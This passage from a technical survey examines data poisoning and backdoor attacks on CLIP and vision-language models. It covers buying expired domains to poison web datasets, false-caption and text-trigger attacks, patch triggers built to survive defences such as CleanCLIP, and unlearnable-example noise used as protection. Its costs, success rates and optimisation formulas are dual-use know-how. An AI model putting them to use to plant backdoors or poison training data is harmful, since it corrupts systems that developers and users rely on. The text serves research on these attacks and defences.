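In that experiment, the attacker could insert any picture with any caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get such pairs into a real dataset. Large image-caption datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses a list downloads the pictures themselves. If a domain on the list expires because its owner stops paying for it, anyone who buys it can serve different pictures from the listed addresses.

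LAION-400M lists about 400 million image-text pairs, and 0.71% of its images were on expired domains. An attacker with \$1,000 could buy enough of these domains to control at least 0.05% of the dataset, and controlling 0.01% cost no more than \$60 a year. The newer COYO-700M was already open to the attack on the day of its release, because collecting it took nearly a year and some domains lapsed during that time.

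The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked for signs that someone had already used the method by looking for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, owned by a reseller showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

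The published list fixes the captions, so an attacker who buys a domain can change only the images. To make CLIP label some unrelated picture "apple", the attacker finds 1,000 captions that contain the word "apple" and whose images are hosted on domains for sale, buys those domains, and serves the unrelated picture at all 1,000 addresses. As in Carlini and Terzis, this pairs one picture with many captions for the wrong class.

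Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 on the poisoned data. They picked ten wrong labels, each with its own picture, and replaced 1,000 images per label. The attack succeeded for 60% of the labels. For another ten harmless pictures, they replaced images whose captions the dataset had marked as unsafe, to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag the pictures. The filter, which compares a picture's CLIP vector with those of a list of unsafe concepts, wrongly flagged 90% of them.

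One thousand pictures out of 400 million is 0.00025%, the rate given in the main text. An appendix gives 0.000025%, which is ten times too low. Both rates are for a single target. The experiment poisoned all 20 targets in one training run to save money, so about 20,000 pictures were replaced, or 0.005% of the data.

The results come from one model and ten pictures per goal, with six successes for the first goal and nine for the second. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 26% to 88% and 55% to almost 100%, respectively. The results show that the attack can work at the scale of CLIP's original training set, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often. They also don't include success rates for fewer than 1,000 replacements, so an attacker might need far fewer.

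The method fails against anyone who already has a copy of the pictures. It also fails if the list includes a cryptographic hash of every picture (a short code that changes when the file does) and the downloader checks the hash. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers.

### Writing better false captions

An attacker who can write captions can poison the data without changing any pixels, but the wording affects how well the attack works. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, noticed that captions taken from a class also describe backgrounds, some of which fit the class poorly. For the label "boat", the caption "a boat on a calm lake" should link an image to the class more cleanly than "a boat in a car park".

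Their method first separates each caption's background from its subject. It deletes up to a fixed number of words in every possible way, which leaves a set of fragments. Let $E_T$ and $E_I$ be the text and image encoders of a public CLIP model, $x$ the picture that the caption originally described, and $z$ the average vector of several prompts naming the class. The method keeps the fragment $b$ with the highest value of

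$$\cos\big(E_T(b),\,E_I(x)\big) - \cos\big(E_T(b),\,z\big)$$

This fragment describes the picture well without naming the class. The method then ranks the captions by how close their background fragments are to $z$, so captions that mention lakes rank above those that mention car parks.

In a collection of a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than the 30 that Yao and colleagues wanted, so a second component generates more. It adds a little of the picture's vector to the caption's vector, and a text decoder turns the result into new sentences. The program keeps the sentences that share the fewest words with those it has already chosen. The attacker computes all this with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and needs no knowledge of the model under attack.

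Yao and colleagues chose 24 pictures, gave each a random wrong class and wrote 35 false captions for each. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on a million pairs from each of two datasets:

| Training data | Earlier caption attack | ToxicTextCLIP | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 62.5% | 95.83% | 33.4% → 32.2% |
| YFCC | 66.67% | 91.67% | 11.0% → 9.0% |

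With 24 targets, 95.83% is 23 successes and 62.5% is 15. With only the ranking or only the new captions removed, the method still succeeded for 20 or 21 targets, so the experiment doesn't show which component matters more. The paper's text and table differ on which number goes with which removed component. The attack also succeeded for 54% to 83% of the targets under three training methods designed to resist poisoning.

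ToxicTextCLIP used 35 poisoned pairs per million for each target, while Carlini and Terzis used one per million, so these rates don't show that ToxicTextCLIP is twice as strong as the 2021 attack. The earlier caption attack in the table also exceeded 40% at 35 pairs per million.

Yao and colleagues also planted triggers in text. They paired boat pictures with captions from other classes and ended every caption with the sentence "Please return high-quality results." Searching for pictures using an unrelated caption that ended in this sentence then returned a boat as the first result 98.68% of the time. This backdoor is in the text encoder, so it would not affect a classifier with a fixed list of labels unless the attacker could also add the trigger to one of them.

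### Poisoning a whole class

To affect pictures that CLIP has never seen, the attacker has to poison a class instead of a single image. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) attached captions about sheep to pictures of aeroplanes and fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/32 on data that included 125 of these pairs, or 0.08% of the total. They then used new captions about sheep to search a separate set of pictures. An aeroplane appeared among the first ten results for 93.6% of these captions, compared with 20% for randomly chosen captions.

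A second test poisoned 1,420 pairs, or 0.24% of a larger dataset, to make searches for boats return dogs. A dog appeared in the first ten results for 51.6% of the boat captions, up from 11.6%. But a dog came first for only 1.2% of them, below the 2.4% for random captions.

A zero-shot classifier uses only the top label, so these search results don't necessarily mean wrong labels. A picture of an aeroplane may move closer to "sheep" and still be closest to "aeroplane", because the training data still contains correctly captioned pictures of aeroplanes. Yang and colleagues tried every combination of 20 classes and found "person" the hardest target. People appear in the pictures of many other classes, so there were more correct captions to counteract the small share of false ones.

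The experiment also addresses Carlini and Terzis's worry that the text encoder might learn the false association instead of the image encoder. In the sheep test, Yang and colleagues trained both encoders, then repeated the attack with one of them frozen. The first aeroplane appeared at an average rank of 2.2 with both encoders trainable, 3.0 with only the image encoder trainable and 3.5 with only the text encoder trainable, so either encoder can learn the association. When both were trainable, the image vectors moved further, which is what an attacker targeting a single picture needs.

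### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Some people poison pictures to protect them. An unlearnable example is a picture with faint noise across the whole image, meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from it. The attacker may be the owner of the photographs, and the victim may be someone who trains on them without permission. The attack is untargeted, since any failure of the model serves the attacker's purpose.

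Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, extended the idea from ordinary classifiers to CLIP. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of a CLIP model, $x_i$ and $c_i$ for picture $i$ and its caption, and $\delta_i$ for the noise, the basic method solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\,\{(x_i+\delta_i,\;c_i)\}\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8$$

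where 8 is the largest permitted change to a colour value out of 255. An adversarial example raises the loss, but here both steps lower it. The owner trains a stand-in CLIP on the noisy pictures for a while, then holds it fixed and uses PGD to change the noise so that the loss falls further. The two steps alternate until the loss is close to zero.

The noise comes to encode the caption. A model trained on these pictures can match each one to its caption using the noise alone, which is far easier than recognising a dog or a beach. Once it does, the gradient almost vanishes, and training stalls before the model has learned what the pictures show. Clean pictures lack this noise, so the model has little basis for matching them to captions.

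Captions make this harder than class labels do, because a classifier with ten classes needs only ten codes, while nearly every caption is different. Liu and colleagues therefore also put three or five trigger words in front of each caption and optimised them together with the noise, so that the model only has to link the noise to the trigger words. They call this method MEM (Multi-step Error Minimization). One caption became "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow".

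They trained CLIP models from scratch on protected pictures, then used them to search for the captions of clean pictures. In *T2UE*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without the trigger words, because an owner might protect only the picture. They also introduced a generator that produces the noise from the caption alone, so nobody has to upload a private photograph to protect it. The table gives the share of clean pictures for which a correct caption appeared in the first ten results on Flickr30k, a set of 31,000 captioned photographs.

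| Protection | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| Noise only, basic method | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| MEM, three trigger words | 3.8% | 47.6% (words left out) |
| Noise generated from the caption (T2UE) | | 18.2% |
| Random guessing | 1.0% | 1.0% |

MEM's noise has almost no effect without the added words, so someone could defeat it by deleting the first few words of each caption. The basic method does not have this weakness, and it worked better on the larger dataset. It reduced the score only from 22.7% to 13.8% on the 8,000 pictures of Flickr8k, but from 65.1% to 1.7% on the much larger MSCOCO, where MEM with three words gave the same result.

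In all these tests, every training picture had been altered to protect it. Ma and colleagues varied the share of altered pictures for ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy was 90% with no pictures altered, 68% with 80% altered, and 10%, the level of guessing, with all of them altered. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that partial poisoning works, but some of the drop to 68% may come from having only a fifth as many clean pictures to learn from. To ruin a model trained on 400 million pairs this way, an attacker would probably have to alter nearly all of them. For an individual owner, the realistic goal is to keep a model from learning their own photographs.

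Pretrained models present another obstacle. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) points out that most studies of unlearnable examples train models from scratch, while people who misuse data usually start from pretrained weights. Liu and colleagues did test pretrained models, pairing photographs of celebrities with invented names, protecting them with MEM and fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP models on them. With a ResNet-50, the same architecture they had used to compute the noise, protection cut the share of test photographs for which the correct name appeared in the first ten results from 80.7% to 6.7%. With a ViT-B/32, the share fell only from 94% to 93.3%. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that larger models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, may resist existing methods even better.

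*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) designs whole-image noise for that kind of model. It assumes that someone fine-tunes LLaVA on a person's private photographs so that the model will name the person in other pictures. The noise has the same limit of 8 levels, but it does not encode the caption. Instead, PGD adjusts the noise to push the vision component's output for the photograph away from its clean value, $z$, and towards $-z$. The model then learns to associate the name with a region of its vector space where clean photographs of the person never fall.

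Without protection, the fine-tuned LLaVA revealed the person's identity in 94.00% of tests. This fell to 2.14% when the owner had protected all the photographs, but only to 50.69% when the owner had protected 80% of them. These rates come from a language model's answers, and Miao and colleagues did not test zero-shot classification with CLIP. Whoever collects the photographs can also weaken the noise. With all the photographs protected, strong blurring raised the rate to 32.40%, and cleaning them with a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise, raised it to 28.15%. Miao and colleagues also protected photographs against two other models, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but computed new noise for each, so an owner would need to know or guess which model the photographs will train.

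## Poisoning CLIP's own training data through regions

A false caption on one photograph changes how CLIP labels that photograph and little else. To control how CLIP labels new pictures, an attacker needs a trigger that can be added to any picture. When the attacker poisons CLIP's training data, the trigger is usually an image region, such as a small patch that recurs in the poisoned training pairs.

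### How a pattern becomes a shortcut

Carlini and Terzis turned their attack on single pictures into a backdoor by changing one step. Instead of pairing one picture with many captions, they overlaid the same patch $e$ on many different pictures $x_i$. They paired these with captions from a set $C$ that mentions the target class:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(x_i \oplus e,\; c_i) : c_i \in C\}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the patch over the pixels beneath it. All the captions came from the training set, so the attacker did not need to know which prompts the finished classifier would use.

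Suppose the target is "basketball" and the poisoned pictures show a beach, a kitchen and a train, each with a small checkerboard in the top left corner. The contrastive loss pulls each picture's vector towards a caption about basketball. Linking the checkerboard to basketball lowers the loss for every poisoned pair, while memorising one beach picture lowers it for only that pair, so the gradients from all the poisoned pictures add up in the direction of the checkerboard link. Gradients for sand or cupboards differ from picture to picture, and thousands of correctly captioned beaches and kitchens counteract them. Clean pictures do not contain the checkerboard, so they do little to weaken its link with basketball. After training, the model also classifies a photograph of an apple as "basketball" when the checkerboard is added, even if the photograph was never in the poisoned data.

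Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² ATTACK*, looked for this effect inside the encoder. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to classify CIFAR-10 images, once on clean data and once on data with a patch backdoor. For four attention heads near the end of the network, they listed the five concepts that best described what each head responded to. In the clean model, adding the patch to the input changed at most one of a head's five concepts. In the backdoored model, it replaced all five in two heads, four in another and none in the last. Four heads are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with a shortcut that uses only part of the encoder. That would also explain why backdoored models still label ordinary images correctly.

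### How small and how rare the patch can be

Carlini and Terzis used a 16×16-pixel patch, which covers 0.5% of a 224×224 image. They placed it in the top left corner of 300 of the 3 million images in Conceptual Captions. A zero-shot classifier built on the poisoned model gave the target label to about 50% of images with the patch. The experiment took a lot of compute because each model could hold only one backdoor, and they trained 32 models for every setting.

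The patch also made unrelated pictures look alike to the encoder. Two random pictures had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two random pictures with the patch had 0.78. A rough model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a triggered picture's vector, before scaling, is the sum of a content vector of length 1 and a fixed patch vector of length $k$ at right angles to it. Two such pictures then have a similarity of

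$$\frac{0.1 + k^2}{1 + k^2}$$

which equals 0.78 when $k \approx 1.76$. In this model, 0.5% of the pixels contribute more to the vector than the rest of the picture does.

In further tests, Carlini and Terzis measured the rise in similarity instead of the success rate because it takes less compute. They divided the rise by the spread of similarities between clean pictures to get a z-score. (Their formula divides by the variance, but the scores they report fit the standard deviation.) The rise from 0.1 to 0.78 is about five standard deviations.

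The best position for the patch depended on the number of poisoned pictures. With 75, a patch that was always in the corner reached a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions had almost no effect. Above about 300, random positions gave a much stronger attack than the corner, and the patch worked wherever it appeared at test time. An encoder apparently needs more examples to learn a pattern whose position varies, but it then generalizes better.

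The number of poisoned pictures mattered more than their share of the data. With 300, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pictures. With 75, it kept its strength in datasets of up to a million pictures but weakened at two and three million. If only the number mattered, 300 pictures might be enough to poison the 400 million pairs behind the original CLIP, but the largest dataset tested was less than a hundredth of that size. If the attacker instead had to keep the share at 0.01%, they would need 40,000 pictures.

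A 2×2 patch failed, but a 4×4 patch began to work with only 75 poisoned pictures. Enlarging the patch to 16×16 helped further, but 32×32 brought no clear gain. Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, while z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 for models with 5 million parameters and from 5.1 to 5.9 for those with 30 million.

The backdoor sometimes worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on a linear classifier trained on the same encoder's image vectors, and this difference remained unexplained. For attacks on single pictures, the two classifiers had always failed together.

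CLIP's geometry may explain this. In the apple example, a photograph and its correct caption had a similarity of only 0.28, so a vector can move close to the captions of a class without coming near its photographs. A zero-shot classifier would predict the class the patch indicates because it compares pictures with text, but a linear classifier might not, because it learns where the photographs lie.

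### A patch optimised for the target class

A checkerboard is unrelated to basketball, so training has to create the association, and further training on clean data can weaken it. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a patch designed so that CLIP already places it near the target class, "banana", before any poisoning.

They kept the weights of OpenAI's CLIP fixed and adjusted the pixels of a 16×16 patch to minimise

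$$L = L_t + \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\; L_p + \lambda_2 L_n + \eta\big)$$

$L_t$ is the contrastive loss with banana captions as the correct answers, so lowering it moves triggered pictures closer to those captions. $L_p$ is the distance between the triggered pictures and real photographs of bananas. $L_n$ is minus the distance between each triggered picture and the same picture without the patch. With $\lambda_2$ and $\eta$ both set to 1, the second part of the loss reaches zero once the triggered pictures are at least 1 closer to the bananas than to their own originals. The weight $\lambda_1$ was 500.

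Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) had the patch and a banana caption. CLIP already ranked "banana" second for a third of the poisoned images, another third looked very unlike bananas, and the rest were random.

To imitate a cautious user, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model again on 100,000 clean pairs, once with the ordinary contrastive loss and once with CleanCLIP, a fine-tuning method designed to disable backdoors. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures with the trigger that the zero-shot classifier labelled "banana".

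| Trigger | Poisoned model | After clean fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch (BadNet) | 96.34% | 64.52% | 17.13% |
| TrojanVQA, from an attack on visual question answering | 98.21% | 84.50% | 44.30% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |

All three triggers work almost every time at first, so the optimisation mainly affects how long they keep working. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 58.6% to about 54% during the clean fine-tuning, but an unpoisoned model lost about as much.

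Both parts of the loss contributed. After CleanCLIP, a patch optimised only towards the captions still succeeded 74% of the time, and one optimised only towards the photographs succeeded 65% of the time. Optimising towards both raised the rate to 88%, and selecting the pictures added another two points.

BadCLIP's optimised patch outperformed the older triggers by the widest margin on the linear classifier. It fooled that classifier 99.14% of the time, while none of the five older triggers tested there succeeded more than 0.2% of the time, even though most had worked well on the zero-shot classifier. This fits the geometric explanation, since only the BadCLIP patch had been pulled towards photographs of the target class as well as its captions.

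Liang and colleagues assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights, controls the fine-tuning and publishes the finished model. They argue that the attacker could just as well publish the poisoned pairs and let the victim train on them. In their main experiments, however, they poisoned the same model they had designed the patch for. A developer who trains CLIP from scratch would start from other weights, and the patch might have no special meaning in that model.

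The patch may also work partly as an ordinary adversarial example, and clean fine-tuning would not necessarily remove this part of the effect. The patch is optimised to mislead CLIP without any poisoning, and the main results table gives no success rate for it on the clean model. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives this concern some support. It reports that another optimised trigger, BLTO, succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on unpoisoned encoders.

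### Pasting a segmented object beside the trigger

The attacks described so far add a patch to a picture and leave the rest unchanged. CorruptEncoder, introduced in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to segmenting an object and poisoning with it. It cuts objects out of photographs and builds new training pictures from the pieces.

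Their main experiments use contrastive learning without captions. Training takes two random crops of each picture and adjusts the encoder so that crops of the same picture get similar vectors and crops of different pictures get different ones. The second crop takes the place of CLIP's caption. Someone later trains a linear classifier on the encoder's vectors, using labelled pictures.

If one crop of a poisoned picture shows a dog and the other shows the trigger, training pulls their embeddings together. A classifier that learns to recognise the dog will then also label any picture with the trigger as "dog".

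Zhang and colleagues drew masks by hand around the objects in three photographs of the target class. For each poisoned picture, they pasted one of the objects into a photograph of an unrelated scene and added a 40×40 patch of random colours as the trigger. An earlier attack, PoisonedEncoder, reused whole photographs and so also tied the trigger to their backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using only the object and changing the scene each time, so that only the object and the trigger recur.

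The attacker wants the two crops to catch the object and the trigger separately. Let $o$ be the area of the object, $e$ the area of the trigger, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ two square crops with sides of length $s$. Then

$$p_1(s) = \Pr\{V_1 \subset o \,\text{ and }\, V_1 \cap e = \emptyset\}, \qquad p_2(s) = \Pr\{V_2 \supset e \,\text{ and }\, V_2 \cap o = \emptyset\}$$

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

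where $S$ is the shorter side of the picture. The conditions differ because a piece of a dog is still recognisable, while the crop with the trigger has to contain all of it.

Zhang and colleagues proved which arrangement gives the highest $p$. If the object and the trigger are side by side, the object should be at the edge of the picture and the trigger in the centre of the remaining rectangle. The picture should be exactly as tall as the object. They found no formula for the best width, but calculated numerically that it is about twice the width of the object. The same rules apply, turned by 90 degrees, when one is above the other.

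In a picture 400 pixels wide and 200 high, with a 200×200 object and a separate 40×40 trigger, a 100×100 crop has 300×100 possible positions. In 100×100 of them, a third, it lies inside the object. In 60×60 of them, or 12%, it contains the trigger and misses the object. The chance that, of two independent random crops, the first lies inside the object and the second contains only the trigger is therefore 4%. Doubling the height of the picture reduces this to 0.4%, because most crops then land on useless background. If the trigger touched the side of the object, the chance would be close to zero, because hardly any crop could contain the whole trigger without part of the object.

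Averaging over all crop sizes gives $p \approx 2.2\%$, or 4.5% if either crop may show the object. The experiments used 200 passes through the data, so 650 such pictures would produce about 5,800 useful pairs of crops.

Those 650 pictures made up 0.5% of the training set, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the share of pictures containing the trigger that received the target label, averaged over three trials. SSL-Backdoor pastes the trigger onto photographs of the target class, and CTRL hides it in the picture's frequencies.

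| Pictures to classify | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| Another 100 ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
| Pets | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1% | 18% | 44.4% | 89% |

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL used 650 photographs of the target class, while CorruptEncoder used three. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, from 60.8% without an attack to 61.2% for the second row.

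Other measurements support the explanation that the attack works through random cropping. The attack succeeded most often when the picture was twice as wide as the object, as the calculation had predicted. When Zhang and colleagues trained without random cropping, the attack's success rate fell from 89.9% to 2%, though the encoder also lost about half its accuracy.

With so few photographs, the encoder may place an object outside its own class in vector space, and the trigger then leads to a label the attacker did not intend. CorruptEncoder+, an extended version, therefore adds composites that join a reference photograph to another photograph of the same class. On the pets task, five extra photographs raised the attack's success rate from 72.1% to 93.6%.

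CorruptEncoder+ did much worse in a later test by Chen and colleagues on ImageNet-100. Its success rate was 55.1% with MoCo v2, the training method that Zhang's group had mostly used, and between 20% and 42% with three other methods. SSL-Backdoor, which had been almost useless in the original comparison, beat it with two of the four methods. Longer training may explain part of the difference. The success rate of CorruptEncoder+ reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data and then often declined, and Chen's group reported the value after 300 passes. The ranking of these attacks therefore depends on the set-up, and 89.9% is closer to a good case than to a typical one.

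### What changes when the data has captions

In CLIP's training, the object and the trigger no longer have to share a picture, because a caption can connect them. Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack accordingly. Half of the poisoned pairs show the trigger in a random scene, with a caption such as "a photo of a dog". The other half show a cut-out dog in a random scene, with the same kind of caption. If $f_e$, $f_t$ and $f_o$ are the vectors of a triggered picture, the caption and a picture of the object, the attack relies on the chain

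$$f_e \approx f_t \quad\text{and}\quad f_t \approx f_o \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_e \approx f_o$$

The placement theorem isn't needed here, because the trigger can go anywhere in its scene. The image-caption pairs with the dog have truthful captions, so a check for mismatched captions would probably pass them.

The chain is reliable only when both similarities on the left are high. If both are 0.9, the angles between the vectors are about 26 degrees each, and the similarity on the right is at least 0.62. If both are near 0.3, which is more typical of CLIP, the similarity on the right can even be negative. The attack then depends on whether training happens to move the pictures' embeddings closer together.

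Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 500 (0.1%) were poisoned. They compared their attack with Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor, using the same number of poisoned pairs and a 16×16 trigger for both attacks.

| Target class | Patch backdoor | CorruptEncoder for captions |
|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 94% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 96% | 96.6% |
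| Rottweiler | 0% | 57% |
| Komondor | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet | 0.1% | 89% |

Few of the training pairs are about the two dog breeds or the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The simple attack could link the trigger to the word "komondor", but the model had hardly learned what a komondor looks like. The cut-out dogs linked the word to the breed's appearance.

These scores come from a linear classifier, which does not use the text encoder. A zero-shot classifier compares the triggered picture with the prompt "a photo of a komondor", so the attack needs only a link between the trigger and the caption. The zeros in the table therefore do not show that the plain patch fails on a zero-shot classifier. Liang and colleagues found that the plain patch scored 96% on the zero-shot classifier and 0.18% on the linear one. For CLIP, segmenting the object is probably most useful to an attacker who expects the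 victim to train a new classifier on the image vectors.

Noisy Alignment, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduced, starts from a different weakness. A photograph of a panda with a trigger still looks mostly like a panda, and the panda may dominate the vector. Let $u$ be the vector of a reference picture of the target class, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the vector of the triggered picture. Splitting $v$ into a part along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it gives

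$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}, \qquad \alpha = v\cdot u$$

The attacker can raise the similarity by increasing $\alpha$ or by shrinking the remainder, which encodes the panda. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the remainder has length 1, the similarity is 0.45. Halving that length raises the similarity to 0.71 with $\alpha$ unchanged. To train the encoder to ignore the panda, Noisy Alignment puts a whole triggered photograph next to a whole photograph of the target class, again in a picture twice as wide as it is tall. When the encoder was trained without captions, the attack succeeded 65% to 97% of the time on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method.

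Poisoning captioned data requires little of this construction. Chen and colleagues pasted the trigger onto 250 random pictures and paired them with sentences about the target class, which is nearly the same method Carlini and Terzis used in 2021. The 250 pictures were 0.5% of a 50,000-pair training set (printed as 0.05% in the paper), fifty times the share with which Carlini and Terzis reached a 50% success rate.

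| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 60.2% | 100% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 99.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained from scratch | 16.2% | 93.1% |

The weakness does not depend on the exact form of the loss, since it also appears in SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and caption. The model trained from scratch learned the backdoor even though it was poor at its ordinary task.

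Chen and colleagues also tested whether the choice of pictures matters. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with triggered pictures of unrelated things and 87.1% of the time with triggered pictures of the target class. The lower rate makes sense, because an encoder can match a dog to "a photo of a dog" without using the patch. But SSL-Backdoor's poisoned pictures, which also show the target class with a trigger, gave 99.9%, and Noisy Alignment's side-by-side composites gave 91.3%. At this poisoning rate, nearly any recurring patch works on CLIP, and the careful layouts that help attacks on encoders trained without captions bring no visible benefit.

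### Natural content as the trigger

An attacker can also choose a trigger that is already in the pictures. In the Concept Confusion attack, Hu and colleagues pick a concept such as water, find the training pictures that contain it most clearly and give those pictures the target label, without changing any pixels. In their illustration, the trained model labels a duck on the water as a boat. Any photograph with enough water in it can trigger the attack at test time, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the picture.

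To score pictures for a concept, the attack takes 50 photographs that contain it and 50 that do not, and fits a linear boundary between their image vectors. The direction $c_k$ at right angles to the boundary represents concept $k$. The poisoned set is then

$$D^{(p)} = \Big\{(x,\, y_{\text{target}}) : \frac{f(x)\cdot c_k}{\|c_k\|^2} \ge \sigma\Big\}$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and the threshold $\sigma$ selects the top 1% of the training pictures.

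Across ten concepts, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, 93.5% to 96.4% of the time on CIFAR-100, and 90.0% to 93.6% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more varied pictures. Clean accuracy fell by at most three points.

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. The default CIFAR-10 test uses "airplane" as both the trigger concept and the target label. The pictures with the highest airplane scores are almost certainly airplanes, so relabelling them as airplanes changes nothing, and a clean model would score nearly as well. The other concepts avoid this problem, but CIFAR-10 has no kitchen class, so the "oven" pictures are just the ones that score highest for "oven". The encoder may have learned to recognise a narrow cluster of similar pictures rather than ovens in general.

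The attack also differs from CLIP's usual training. Hu and colleagues attached a classifier to the image encoder and fine-tuned both on labels, without captions, and they assume that the attacker controls this process. The attack also doesn't mark out a region. A headlight covers only part of a picture, but the score comes from the whole image's vector, and no mask records where the headlight is. Still, the results show that a backdoor can respond to something other than an object added to the image. Screening the pixels of the training data would find nothing to remove.

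Someone who poisons captioned web data could try the same idea by giving false captions to photographs that share some ordinary object. The many correctly captioned photographs of that object would weaken the association between the object and the false caption, a problem that a rare patch doesn't have. The experiment reduced this problem because the attack gave the target label to every training picture whose concept score passed the threshold.

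### Masked changes under true captions

Most of these attacks need false captions, which a careful reviewer could notice. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original captions and changes only part of each training image. It attacks LLaVA and three other models that answer in text, and uses CLIP only as a stand-in for computing the changes.

The attacker first computes a universal perturbation, a single layer of noise that disrupts CLIP's match between picture and caption on many images. Adding this noise, the trigger, to a picture produces a triggered image. The attacker then crafts the poisoned pictures so that their features resemble those of the triggered image.

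The next step chooses the region. A separate image classifier computes a Grad-CAM map, which shows how much each part of a picture contributed to a chosen class. The parts above a threshold form a mask $M$, which tends to cover the main subject without following its outline exactly. A diffusion model then repaints the picture $x$. At each step, gradients from CLIP push the result towards the triggered image and its description. The attack keeps the repainted version $\hat{x}$ only inside the mask:

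$$x_{\text{poison}} = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot \hat{x}$$

CBV divides an image into a fixed background and an editable region, as M-IFGSM does, but it confines its changes to that region only in the training images. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger noise to the whole image.

Guo and colleagues wanted the models to write "dog" instead of "people" when a triggered picture showed a person. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, this worked for 84% to 88% of triggered images in the captioning task, depending on the model. Five older attacks that also kept the true labels never exceeded 15%. With 2% poisoned, the success rate on LLaVA was about 60%. These poisoning rates are hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% in the patch backdoor, so hiding the attack from someone who reads the captions takes much more poisoned data.

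The mask made the poisoned images look more like the originals. Their structural similarity to the originals, which equals 1 for identical images, was 0.71 with the mask and 0.55 without it. This comparison measured only appearance, so it does not show whether confining the changes weakened the backdoor.

None of these attacks uses M-IFGSM's object noise as training data for CLIP, though CBV comes closest. The noise would make a poor trigger because M-IFGSM computes it separately for each photograph, so the encoder would have no fixed pattern to learn. Training on the noisy photographs with their true captions would resemble adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from attacked images with the correct labels. False captions could poison the model without any noise, as they did for Carlini and Terzis.

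A targeted version with true captions seems more promising for an attacker. If photographs of apples carried noise that moved them towards "ball", the encoder might learn to connect ball-like features with the word "apple", much as CBV connects the features of a triggered image with an innocent caption. Zeybey and colleagues did not test this, because they used their altered photographs only to train the 3D model.

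## How region-level and whole-image poisoning differ

An attacker who can change every pixel of a single photograph can always do at least as much damage as one who can change only the object. This advantage may disappear once the photographs are used to train a 3D model, but Zeybey and colleagues did not compare the two attacks. When attackers poison training data instead, they usually use false captions on a whole picture to change how CLIP labels that picture, and a recurring patch to change how it labels any picture containing the patch.

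### Strength on a single photograph

Suppose two attackers can each change a colour value by at most $\epsilon$, and one of them must stay inside a mask. If $m_i$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, their permitted changes are

$$\mathcal{W} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \{\delta \in \mathcal{W} : \delta_i = 0 \text{ wherever } m_i = 0\}$$

Every change in $\mathcal{R}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{W}$, so

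$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{R}} J(X+\delta,\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{W}} J(X+\delta,\,y)$$

The best masked attack can match the best unmasked one but cannot beat it. This also holds under any other limit that applies equally to both attackers, such as a cap on the total size of the noise.

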